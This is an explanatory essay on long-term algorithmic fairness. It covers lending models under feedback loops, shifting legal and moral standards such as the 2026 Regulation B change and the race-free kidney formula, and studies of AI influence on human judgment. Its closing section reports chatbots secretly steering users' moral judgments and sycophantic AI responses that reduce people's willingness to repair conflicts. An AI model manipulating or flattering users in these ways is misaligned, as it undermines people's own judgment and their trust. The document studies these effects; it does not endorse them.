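A lender that knows its decisions will change its future applicants can plan for this. The usual mathematical framework is a Markov decision process, which Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a survey of the field. For a lender, it has these parts:

- The state s is the situation at the start of a round, such as the distribution of credit scores in each group.
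- The action a is what the lender decides in that round, such as a threshold for each group.
- The transition T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, given the current state and action. It contains everything the model assumes about how loans change people.
- The reward R(s, a) is the lender's profit in that round.

A policy specifies an action for every state. The lender looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

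E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

where the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that gives later rounds less weight.

The fairness constraint limits which policies the lender may choose. One version, return parity, requires that the expected total benefit to the two groups over all rounds differ by no more than a small amount ε. Other methods add up the violations from each round and limit the sum, but the lender in the two-year table would pass with a sum of zero. Gohar and colleagues describe an alternative by Xu and colleagues, the long-term benefit rate, which divides the total number of qualified people a lender accepted across all rounds by the total number of qualified people who applied. This rate would show the difference between 74 and 56 percent.

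Some criteria, such as equal improvability, are based on what refused applicants could achieve. Equal improvability requires refused applicants in every group to have the same chance of qualifying after a limited amount of effort. Suppose that much effort can make a middling applicant strong but can't do the same for a weak one. The profit-only lender then violates the criterion, because everyone it refuses in A could qualify but only half of those it refuses in B could.

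To find a good policy, a lender has to know the transition or learn it. As Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, existing methods either assume knowledge of how decisions affect people or learn it by exploration. A small random sample would show how refused applicants repay, but to learn the transition, the lender also has to follow people into later rounds. Methods that learn by trial and error need a lot of data, and Gohar and colleagues consider them often unsuitable for real decisions. If each loan runs for five years, ten rounds would take fifty years. Most methods also require knowing each person's group, which privacy laws may prevent.

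### When the fairer policy also pays the lender

So far, fairness has cost the lender money. Valdrighi and colleagues ask when a fairer policy would turn out better for the lender too, once its decisions have changed the applicants. They consider a range of policies that each minimise

(1 − λ) × (lender's loss) + λ × (unfairness)

on the old data. The weight λ runs from 0, where only the lender's loss counts, to 1, where only fairness counts. On the old data, each of these policies is the best available compromise for its weight. The researchers then apply each policy, let scores change in response, and apply the same policy again to the changed population.

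An applicant from group B with a 75 percent chance of repaying is exactly at the lender's break-even point, so a loan to this person earns nothing on average. If repaying raises the person's chance of repaying the next loan to 85 percent, that second loan would earn 0.85 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.4 units on average. If the person defaults, the lender can refuse the next application at no cost. The first loan is therefore worth 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 units in the next round, while refusing it is worth nothing.

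Valdrighi and colleagues prove that in such cases, if a lender gives fairness little or no weight, some larger weight would lead to a policy that is at least as good for both the lender and fairness in the next round, and better for at least one of them. The theorem requires that accepting people from the disadvantaged group at the break-even point leaves them, on average, in a state that costs the lender less than if it had refused them. It also assumes "Rawlsian" fairness, under which the lender tries to improve the position of the worse-off group and never lowers any group's acceptance rate.

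An "egalitarian" fairness policy, which is meant to close the gap between the groups, can also do so by refusing loans to people in the better-off group. The lender then loses some good future customers from that group, so it must gain more from the disadvantaged group than it loses. The policy must also not help the disadvantaged group so much that a gap opens in the other direction.

The researchers tested this on the 2003 credit scores, with a default costing the lender five times what a repaid loan earned. A default lowered a person's score by 150 points, and a refusal lowered it by 50. They varied how many points a repaid loan added.

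| Points added by repayment | Fairness weights that were a poor choice | Threshold for black applicants at the smallest better weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | Below 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | Below 0.27 | About 550 |

The profit-seeking threshold for black applicants was about 655, and the threshold for white applicants stayed the same in all three cases. These results are for Rawlsian fairness. Under egalitarian fairness, with 75 points for repayment, the lender did best in the next round by ignoring fairness, because white applicants were the large majority and the egalitarian policy refused more of them.

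The comparison includes only the round after scores have changed, so it omits the fairer policy's cost in the first round. Suppose an applicant has a 70 percent chance of repaying, which would rise to 80 percent after a repaid loan. The first loan loses the lender 0.2 units on average. The second earns 0.2 on average but is made only if the first is repaid, so its expected gain is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the lender is worse off over the two rounds combined. The first loss is tiny for applicants very close to the break-even point, so a slightly fairer policy still benefits the lender, but the table probably overstates how much fairer a lender's policy should be.

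A gain for the lender also doesn't guarantee a gain for borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues ran a version in which scores could only fall. They measured the lender's loss by its errors, including refusals of people who would have repaid. Fairer policies approved more black applicants who were likely to default. Defaulting lowered their chances of repaying in future, so the lender was more often right to refuse them, and its measured accuracy improved. This apparent benefit disappeared when they counted only the lender's profits and losses on the loans it made.

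### Removing the conflict between criteria

Equalized odds and predictive parity conflict only when groups have different base rates, and decisions may be able to equalise those rates. If two groups have the same base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, they must also have the same approval rate and positive predictive value, so all four group criteria can hold at once.

*Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) studies when an employer could close a skills gap between two groups of workers. Workers choose how much to invest in their skills based on how much this improves their chance of being hired. One group starts with lower skills or finds it harder to improve them. If the employer sees only a single interview score and hires everyone above a threshold, it can't achieve both equal productivity and equal error rates. To close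 the skills gap, it has to give the disadvantaged group a stronger incentive by using a different threshold for that group, which makes the error rates unequal.

An employer that assesses several skills can weight the ones workers are able to improve to close the gap, and weight the others to equalise the error rates. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, with enough skills of both types, many such policies exist. However, the weights differ between the groups, so two people with identical interview results can have different chances of being hired. The researchers' algorithm for finding a policy also requires a correct model of how every worker will respond, and few employers could claim to have one.

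### Equal criteria with unequal stakes

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, look at what this kind of solution may demand. In their model, people choose whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, and an algorithm then makes a favourable or unfavourable decision based on imperfect evidence. The stakes, r, are how much better off a person is with the favourable decision. Complying costs each person a different amount, c, and a person complies if

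c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

The difference in brackets is how much complying raises the chance of a favourable decision. If the true positive rate is 80 percent, the false positive rate is 30 percent and a favourable decision is worth 2 units, everyone whose cost of complying is at most 1 unit will comply.

Penn and Patty first equalise the error rates by adding randomness to the decisions, and then adjust the stakes in each group until both groups comply equally often. They prove that this always works in their model. But it may require giving the same decision different consequences for the two groups, such as a larger fine for one.

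Their three examples use bell-shaped cost distributions. A negative cost means that the person would comply without any incentive.

| Costs in X (mean, standard deviation) | Costs in Y | Compliance without incentives, X and Y | Stakes that equalise compliance | Compliance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 50% and 16% | None for X, positive for Y | 50% in both |
| 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 50% and 16% | Positive and equal | 84% in both |
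| 0, 2 | −1, 1 | 50% and 84% | Negative and equal | 16% in both |

In the first example, complying is harder for Y at every level, so with equal stakes Y always complies less. In the second, X includes some people who find it very hard to comply, and a strong enough incentive brings both groups to 84 percent compliance. In the third, equal stakes can produce equal compliance only if they punish people for complying. An auditor who compared only error rates and predictive values would find all three outcomes equally fair.

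Penn and Patty compare unequal stakes to fines that rise with income and to means-tested benefits, but they don't recommend unequal stakes for any particular use. The remedy works only while the stakes stay unequal. Penn and Patty assume that the groups' costs stay the same, so if the authority in the first example later made the stakes equal, Y would again comply less often and the criteria would conflict again.

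### Judging the route as well as the destination

Somerstep and colleagues state that they are concerned with the population's final state, not the steps in between. Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks object to this approach in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*. They argue that work on fair algorithms has concentrated on describing an ideally fair state, and that the whole path to such a state must be morally assessed too. Two policies may lead to the same equal base rates, but one may take much longer or be more likely to go wrong if conditions change.

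In the lending example, suppose the lender could equalise repayment rates in 20 years either by gradually lending to more middling applicants in B or by making risky loans to A until A's repayment rate fell to B's. Both plans would end up satisfying all the group criteria, but the second would ruin borrowers in A.

In lending, the people harmed by a few unfair years are often not the people who benefit from the decades of equality that follow. An applicant who defaults on a risky loan in the second year may never recover, and gains little from fairer rates in the twentieth. Someone who cares mainly about the final state could argue that the later equality justifies the early unfairness, and this argument has some force when the people harmed also benefit later.

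Mathematical planning requires a choice about how much future effects count relative to present ones, though researchers usually don't discuss it. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a harm ten years from now counts about a third as much as the same harm today. With no discounting, a plan may impose any hardship on the first applicants if enough later ones benefit. Return parity doesn't prevent this, because it compares the groups' total benefits regardless of when they occur.

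### Assumptions that decide the answer

The most important quantity in these models is how much a decision changes a person, and researchers have mostly assumed its value. In the lending example, demographic parity lowers group B's average score by 3.8 points if a default lowers a borrower's score by 150 points. If a default lowers it by 75, the same loans raise the group's average by 15 points. Whether the policy helps or harms group B therefore depends on a number that Liu and colleagues chose for their simulation.

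The 2003 credit data don't provide that number. They show how often people with a given score repaid, but not how a loan changed the score of someone the lender would otherwise have refused. The mathematical results show that a fairness constraint can do harm or produce gains that offset its losses, but not which will happen for a particular lender.

Field evidence is scarce. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) tests a model of inequality against American mortgage records, but it too only simulates the effects of policies. A lender could use exploration to measure the effect of its own loans, but it would have to track the later scores of people who never became its customers.

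The models also simplify how people behave. Dankloff et al., in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, point out that most of them assume the same people keep applying, although applicants may give up on a lender they consider unfair. Decisions about some people can also affect whether others apply. If B's middling applicants see their neighbours refused and stop applying, the lender's approval rate in B will rise without any additional loans, and the lender will come closer to demographic parity. Liu and colleagues limited their analysis to one round partly because, over longer periods, changes in the wider economy might matter more than the lender's decisions.

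Even models in which people change over many rounds use the same measure of fairness throughout. If a lender plans 30 years ahead under an equal opportunity constraint, and the law or people's moral views change in that time, its early applicants will have made sacrifices for a goal that people no longer want.

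## When the standard of fairness itself changes

Premise 5 is that the standard of fairness stays the same. But laws and moral views change, often for reasons unrelated to any machine-learning system. A system trained earlier then keeps applying a standard that people have given up, even if its labels were sound and its applicants have not changed.

### Five explanations for a changed label

Several other things can look just like normative drift, a change in what people count as fair. Suppose that in 2016 a lender's panel read the files of applicants who had unpaid medical bills but were otherwise sound, and judged that 20 percent of them deserved a loan. In 2026 the lender's panel reads similar files and says 70 percent. There are at least five possible explanations:

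- The facts changed. Medical bills used to predict default and no longer do, perhaps because hospitals now write off more debts.
- The panel corrected a mistake. Medical bills never predicted default, and the members have found this out.
- The members always disagreed with one another, and the lender happened to recruit more of the lenient ones in 2026. Nobody changed their mind.
- The law changed. Lenders may no longer count medical bills, and the members obey the rule although they still consider the bills relevant.
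- The standard changed. Medical bills predict default as well as ever, and the members know it, but they have come to think it unfair to hold an illness against a borrower.

Only the last of these is normative drift, though real changes often combine several. The explanation affects what the lender owes the people it refused in 2016. If the facts changed, those refusals were right at the time. If the panel was mistaken, it wronged some applicants by its own standard. If the standard changed, people can reasonably disagree about whether the old refusals were unfair.

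### Why the labels fit both new facts and new standards

Suppose each panel member thinks that an applicant with features x deserves a loan if

ρ(x) ≥ t(x)

where ρ(x) is the applicant's chance of repaying and t(x) is the chance the member demands of such an applicant. In 2016 people with medical bills had a 70 percent chance and the member demanded 75, so the answer was no. If their chance rises to 80 percent, the answer becomes yes, with 5 points to spare. If their chance stays at 70 but the member decides to be lenient about illness and demands only 65, the answer is also yes, again with 5 points to spare.

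The labels depend only on the difference between ρ and t, so for any change in the facts, some change in the standard would produce the same labels for every applicant. Both are concept shifts in the statistical sense, and more labels of the same kind would not show which had occurred.

Repayment records help a little. If borrowers with medical bills still repay 70 percent of the time, their chance of repaying has probably not changed, although the panel's beliefs about it may have. A better test is to give today's panel the files and repayment rates from 2016. If the members still say yes, new facts are not the reason. Using the 2016 members would rule out a change of membership, and asking for their reasons would help separate obedience to a law from a change of moral view.

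A change in moral opinion may not show up at all in data without such judgments. It need not affect who applies, what their files contain or whether they repay, so approval rates, true positive rates and predictive values could all stay the same.

### One credit model before and after July 21, 2026

American lending law provides a recent example. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in credit, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply. From 1977 the regulation referred to an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate (disparate-impact liability). In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, removed the test, effective July 21, 2026. Its summary, CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.

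The effects test had three steps. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* explains them using the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall. Applicants first show that the rule excludes far more women than men. The employer must then show that the rule serves a substantial, legitimate purpose, such as reaching the shelves. The applicants can still win if a less discriminatory policy, perhaps providing step stools, would meet the same need.

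Suppose a credit model approves 60 percent of applicants in racial group A and 42 percent in racial group B. The model does not use race, and the lender does not change it. It violates demographic parity by 18 percentage points throughout, but the approval rates alone do not determine whether the lender may use it.

| What else is true of the model | Under the effects test | Under the amended Regulation B |
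|---|---|---|
| The features that cause the gap serve no business need | Could be unlawful | Lawful |
| They serve a real need, and no fairer model would meet it as well | Lawful | Lawful |
| They serve a real need, but a fairer model would meet it as well | Could be unlawful | Lawful |
| The lender chose them in order to exclude group B | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Suppose a consultant finds a second model that approves 59 percent of A and 50 percent of B, with the same default rate and no loss of profit. Until July 20, a lender that knew of this model and kept the old one was taking a legal risk. The numbers in the lender's files were the same on July 21, but since then it has had no reason under the regulation to switch models, or even to look for the second one.

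Even this change was gradual. An executive order of April 2025 had directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. Two bank regulators dropped it from their guidance that summer, according to the notes to the Senate Banking Committee's *Letter to OCC, FDIC, NCUA re Disparate Impact Liability*. In spring 2026 the CFPB reported that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A system that followed what regulators enforced could therefore have changed its criterion many months before one that followed the written regulation, which changed in July 2026.

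### Reasons for and against the rule

The CFPB's main argument is that the best reading of the Act's text covers only intentional discrimination, and that the agency therefore did not need to consider the Act's purpose. The old regulation had based the effects test on the legislative history, the record of what Congress said while making the law. Supporters also expect the rule to simplify compliance. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) welcomes clear standards of evidence and predictable obligations for lenders.

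The Bureau also argued that fear of liability might deter lenders from adopting neutral policies that would expand access to credit, and might lead them to balance approvals by race, which would raise constitutional problems. The concern about balancing is moral as well as legal. If fairness means ignoring a person's race, a lender that adjusts its model to reduce a racial gap is acting unfairly.

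Opponents sued, and the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, the same phrase the Supreme Court had interpreted to cover effects in a 1971 employment case. Congress also rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. The complaint objects that the CFPB gave no example of racial balancing from five decades of the effects test, and warns that models trained on past data can "bake in" earlier discrimination without anyone intending it.

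That last point is the strongest for machine learning. The hospital algorithm that used cost as a label for need disadvantaged Black patients without using race, and nobody had to intend the result. A rule against intentional discrimination would do little about a credit model with the same fault. The concern about racial balancing also has some merit, but it applies more to a lender that sets a separate threshold for each race than to one that removes a useless feature for everyone.

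Two of the four plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, earn money by checking lenders' models for such effects, so they have a financial interest in keeping the old rule. The plaintiffs say in their complaint that the two firms have already lost work as lenders respond to the new rule. If this is widespread, the rule will also reduce the evidence about which models have avoidable gaps.

This is not clearly normative drift. The CFPB says the rule corrects a mistake about what Congress wrote in the 1970s, which would mean the legal standard never changed. The plaintiffs say the agency abandoned the correct standard. Either could be right without any change in the public's view of fairness, and there is little sign of such a change. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the proposal drew roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. People who comment on regulations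 are not a representative sample, but a developer would have no support for treating the new rule as evidence of a new moral consensus.

### Lawsuits and state laws

The National Fair Housing Alliance and other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, so it has been in force since July. The final brief is due on January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the Court may well agree with the CFPB. Two other organisations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that these organisations also challenge the rule's limits on loan programmes for disadvantaged groups and its narrower ban on discouraging people from applying.

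The effects test still applies to some lending after the federal change. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide for consumer lawyers, notes that people can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, a separate federal law. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2015. Borrowers may be able to bring similar claims over car loans and credit cards under state law.

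Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the CFPB. On April 22, the day the federal rule appeared, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there (Orrick, *NYDFS reiterates companies' fair lending obligations under state banking laws*, 2026). About five months later, California's governor signed a Fair Lending Examination Act (McNamara, *California fair lending, condo bills force lenders to adjust*, 2026). *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) describes the bill as a way for the state to enforce anti-discrimination law more actively while federal regulators do less.

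New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes an argument similar to the CFPB's. The association claims that the safest way to comply would be to consider race, which federal law forbids. It also objects that a challenger could rely on census figures instead of the lender's own applicants, and that a housing lender would have to prove that no less discriminatory method existed. No judge had ruled on these claims when the association sued.

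The model with approval rates of 60 and 42 percent may therefore be lawful for a car loan in one state and unlawful for the same loan in New York. A national lender has no single current standard to meet. It cannot ensure compliance in every state by updating its system to the latest federal rule, or by averaging the states' standards, because no state has adopted that average as law.

### Race in the kidney formula

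American kidney medicine changed one of its standards and then applied the new one retroactively. Doctors usually estimate how well the kidneys filter blood by using creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The formula in wide use from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, more creatinine at the same directly measured filtration rate.

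The multiplier mattered for transplants. A patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to accumulate waiting time when the estimate falls to 20 (in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size), and people who have waited longer get priority for a kidney. Take two men aged 50, each with 3.6 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood:

| | Black patient | Other patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula | 21.5 | 18.6 |
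| 2021 formula | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Waiting time starts under the 2009 formula? | No | Yes |
| Waiting time starts under the 2021 formula? | Yes | Yes |

A Black patient reached the limit of 20 only when the estimate without the multiplier had fallen to 17.3. For someone losing 2 units a year, that meant a delay of about 16 months.

In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula that did not use race. The transplant network prohibited race-based formulas the following year. From January 2023 it required hospitals to look for Black patients on their waiting lists who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier, and to have their waiting times corrected. By March 2024, the Associated Press reported, more than 14,300 people had received extra waiting time, an average of two years each.

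The measurements do not quite support seeing this change as the correction of a factual error. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared the old and new formulas with direct measurements. The old formula overestimated filtration by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. The typical error for Black participants is about as large as before, but in the other direction. The new formula is worse by a criterion of equal errors, because the difference between the groups has grown from 3.2 units to 7.5.

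The case for the change therefore rests largely on values. Its supporters held that race is a social category with no place in a biological estimate, and that an estimate that is too high delays treatment for people with failing kidneys. An estimate that is too low can also do harm, by leading doctors to reduce the dose of a drug or reject a willing kidney donor. Facts also mattered, because the usual explanation for the multiplier, a difference in muscle mass, had weak support. Inker and colleagues also found that adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made estimates without race more accurate and brought the groups' errors closer together. Better measurement can therefore reduce the errors that come with a new standard.

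Hospitals could apply the standard to past cases and recalculate eligibility dates only because they had kept the original creatinine results, not just the label "not yet eligible". The correction came too late for people who had died while waiting. It also moved some patients ahead of others, because each kidney can go to only one person. A lender that reconsidered its 2016 refusals would face less conflict, since approving one more loan rarely requires refusing someone else.

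### Labels that age

Old labels can become misleading even if they were recorded correctly. In 1973 the American professional association for what was then called mental retardation lowered the usual upper IQ limit for the diagnosis from about 85 to about 70. About 16 percent of people score below 85 and only 2 percent below 70, so the number who could meet the IQ requirement fell by roughly 86 percent. The same label can therefore describe quite different people in a 1965 file and a 1975 file.

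Later the term changed, while the category mostly stayed the same. In 2010 a federal law, Rosa's Law, replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" without changing who qualified for services. A language filter trained on older documents may treat the old term as neutral, although many readers now find it insulting. Replacing the old term would fix this problem but make the 1973 change in definition harder to see, because files that used different definitions would then share the same modern term.

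The United States added an X gender option to passports in 2022, alongside M and F, and withdrew it in 2025. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, tested commercial programs that label faces. The programs could answer only "male" or "female", so they were wrong about every non-binary person, and more accurate training on those two labels could not have fixed this. In May 2026 the CFPB removed the category for businesses with LGBTQIA+ owners and the detailed subdivisions of race and ethnicity from its small-business lending data. Anyone checking fairness for those groups will have less data to compare with earlier years.

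Evidence also suggests that when labels become outdated, so do the conclusions drawn from them. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, studied a commercial program that many researchers use to score how offensive a text is, and that its owners regularly retrain. When they rescored the same language models' texts with a newer version, the models' ranking changed. The retraining may only have corrected errors, so this does not show that people's views of offensive language had changed. But a developer who relied on the old ranking would have been using a standard that was no longer in use in the program.

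### Delacroix on values that keep moving

Sylvie Delacroix, a philosopher of law, thinks such changes are a normal part of moral life. In fields such as law, medicine and education, people revise their values as they work, often after a case that surprises them, rather than settling their values first and then applying them. A training set contains only judgments made up to a certain date. A system that learns from it can therefore match its community's values well at first and less well each year, even if nothing is wrong with its design.

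In *Taking Turing by surprise?* (2017), Delacroix therefore proposes that decision-support systems should regularly unsettle their users' moral habits instead of sparing them the effort of judging. Part of the concern is that people who rely on a system may stop questioning its standard, but the argument about fixed data would hold even if the system influenced no one.

Retraining answers the objection that the data is fixed, but it can take years to catch up with a changed standard. Suppose the lender always trains on the last ten years of panel judgments, and its system approves an applicant with medical bills if more than half of the panel's labels for such people are favourable. The panel used to approve 20 percent of them and now approves 70 percent. One year after the change, the ten-year average is only 25 percent. It takes six years to reach half, and until then the system refuses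 people whom most of the panel would approve.

### Following change or resisting it

Training on only the last two years would cut the delay from six years to about 15 months, but it would also make the system follow changes that don't last. If the panel became lenient for two years after a newspaper campaign and then returned to its old view, the two-year system would change its decisions and then change them back, while the ten-year system would never change them. No training period is right for both lasting and temporary changes, because the labels look the same until the panel reverses itself.

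Permanent changes can also be for the worse. In the 1930s the US Federal Housing Administration encouraged racial covenants, agreements that kept Black families from buying homes, and many lenders treated this as sound practice. A system that kept up with the profession's standards would have learned to discriminate more. But a system that is never updated preserves whatever errors people were making when it was built. One fixed in 1970 would have gone on treating women as poor credit risks, a practice common among American lenders until Congress prohibited it in 1974.

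Frequent reversals make a changing standard harder to follow. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) formalised a disparate-impact test for housing in 2013 and replaced it with a weaker version in 2020. A court blocked the weaker version, and HUD (2023) restored the earlier approach. In January 2026, HUD proposed to repeal its disparate-impact regulation. Mortgages often last 30 years, so a lender that adopted each version could judge two neighbours with similar loans by different standards.

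How serious the dilemma is depends on one's view of fairness. Conventionalists think that the standards a community accepts at the time determine what is fair. On this view, the old kidney formula was fair while doctors accepted it and became unfair when they stopped. A developer's task is to follow the convention accurately, and a developer who does so cannot be wrong about what is fair. Conventionalists can even defend the corrected waiting times, because a community's present conventions may include a duty to compensate people for past treatment.

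It is hard to say which convention counts. If it is the law, the 60 and 42 percent model became fair for some loans on July 21 but remained open to challenge for others across a state border. If it is public opinion, the CFPB's rule may not have changed the model's fairness at all. The conventionalist also has to accept that lenders who refused loans to women in 1970 treated them fairly by the standards of the time, a claim few people would now defend.

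Others think that a whole community can be mistaken about fairness. On this view, the multiplier was already unfair to Black patients in 2012, when hardly anyone objected, and the lenders of the 1930s were wrong however many of them agreed. A change in people's judgments is evidence about what is fair, and how strong that evidence is depends on what caused the change. A panel that changed its mind after hearing from refused applicants deserves more trust than one that changed its mind because it was tired or afraid of a lawsuit. The risk is that developers will dismiss any change they dislike as a mistake and keep their own standard in the system indefinitely.

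The two sides also disagree about where the argument for lasting validity goes wrong. The conventionalist holds that the criterion was correct until the accepted standard changed, which made premise 5 false. The other side holds that the true standard may never have changed. On this view, the labels accurately recorded what people judged fair, as premise 1 requires, but those people were wrong, so the criterion was already incorrect when the lender adopted it.

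Both sides have reason to reject automatic retraining. The conventionalist needs to know whether new labels reflect a new convention or a few unusual panel members, and the other side needs to know whether the change was an improvement. A lender could keep the date, the original facts and the panel's reasons with every label, and review the criterion when old and new labels disagree. It would change the system only after someone with the authority to approve the new standard had done so, and that person could also decide whether to reopen the old refusals.

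## When the system changes people's judgments of fairness

A machine-learning system can change what people consider fair. People may judge differently because they know an AI will learn from their answers. They may adopt the system's judgments as their own, or come to see whatever the system does often as normal. Premise 5 then fails because of the system. New labels may not reveal the failure, because the system has already influenced the people who provide them.

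### Judging while an AI learns

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject offers below about 30 percent of the total, although someone who cared only about money would accept any offer. Rejecting an offer therefore works like labelling it "unfair" and giving up money to do so.

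In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told about half of the players that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These players rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did. The same happened in a second experiment with 335 people, even among players training an AI that only other people would face. The reported test statistics imply a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second. In the second experiment, players training an AI also rejected more $4 offers, so a system that learned from them would apply a stricter standard than the control group's.

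The change also persisted after people stopped training the AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. When players who had trained an AI returned to play again, the researchers told them that their answers would no longer train one. They still rejected more unfair offers than players who had never trained an AI, and the researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit.

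The stricter answers may express players' considered views of how an AI should behave rather than a distortion of those views. In the first two experiments, players who rejected a $3 offer to teach the AI fairness gave up at most 15 cents. Players who took the money may have been ignoring their own standards. The experiments can't show which is true because the researchers did not ask about motives. Kool suggested that players may just have followed their dislike of unfair offers, "taking the easy way out", according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024).

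Later work by the same team supports Kool's suggestion. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), players trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session. Players who expected to make those proposals themselves still rejected unfair offers, even though accepting them would have taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. All these results come from one team and one game with small stakes, so they are weak evidence about how a lender's panel would behave.

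People who collect labels can also influence the labellers on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests ways to train labellers, or to change the question, so that their choices fit the model of human preferences that the learning algorithm assumes. The labels become easier to learn from, partly because people's answers have moved towards the model the designers assumed.

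### Picking up a system's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied what happens when people work alongside a biased system. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers did so 65 percent of the time.

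The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. The same could happen with fairness labels, because people often reverse their own judgments on close calls.

New participants then judged faces with a partner. They answered, saw the partner's answer, and could change their own. The researchers varied both who the partner was and who participants thought it was, with 50 people in each condition.

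| Real partner | Partner as described | "More sad" answers, first to last block | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 51% to 61% | 33% |
| AI | Human | 51% to 55% | 17% |
| Human | AI | 49% to 55% | 32% |
| Human | Human | 51% on average, no trend | 11% |

The percentages in the third column count only the answers participants gave before they saw their partner's answers, so participants had learned the bias and were not just copying. When participants knew their partner was an AI, their average rose from 50 percent before the interaction to 56 percent during it, an effect of 0.84 standard deviations.

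In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised participants' average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points (0.28 standard deviations). An accurate algorithm lowered their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points (0.32 standard deviations). The two algorithms had about equally strong effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

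Glickman and Sharot confirmed several of these results in follow-up experiments, though they don't know how long the effects last. They also didn't test a full feedback loop, because they didn't retrain the network on responses from the people it had influenced. The tasks with faces and dots have right answers that a researcher can check, which judgments of fairness usually lack.

### Moral advice from chatbots

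Several recent experiments test moral judgments, which are closer to judgments of fairness. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to make their judgments stricter or more lenient. Their ratings moved in the intended direction by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and two weeks later the effect had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1. Conversations with a neutral chatbot had no effect, and participants' views on punishment stayed the same.

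An AI's advice may influence people's moral judgments even when the argument for it is poor or missing. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five influenced people even when it came without a reason. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group's obviously wrong answers. Among 165 participants, an AI that explained its answers influenced moral judgments about as much as a human majority did, even though the answers contradicted common moral norms.

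Chatbots can also affect how people judge their own side of a dispute. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering AI responses can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and can increase their trust in the AI.

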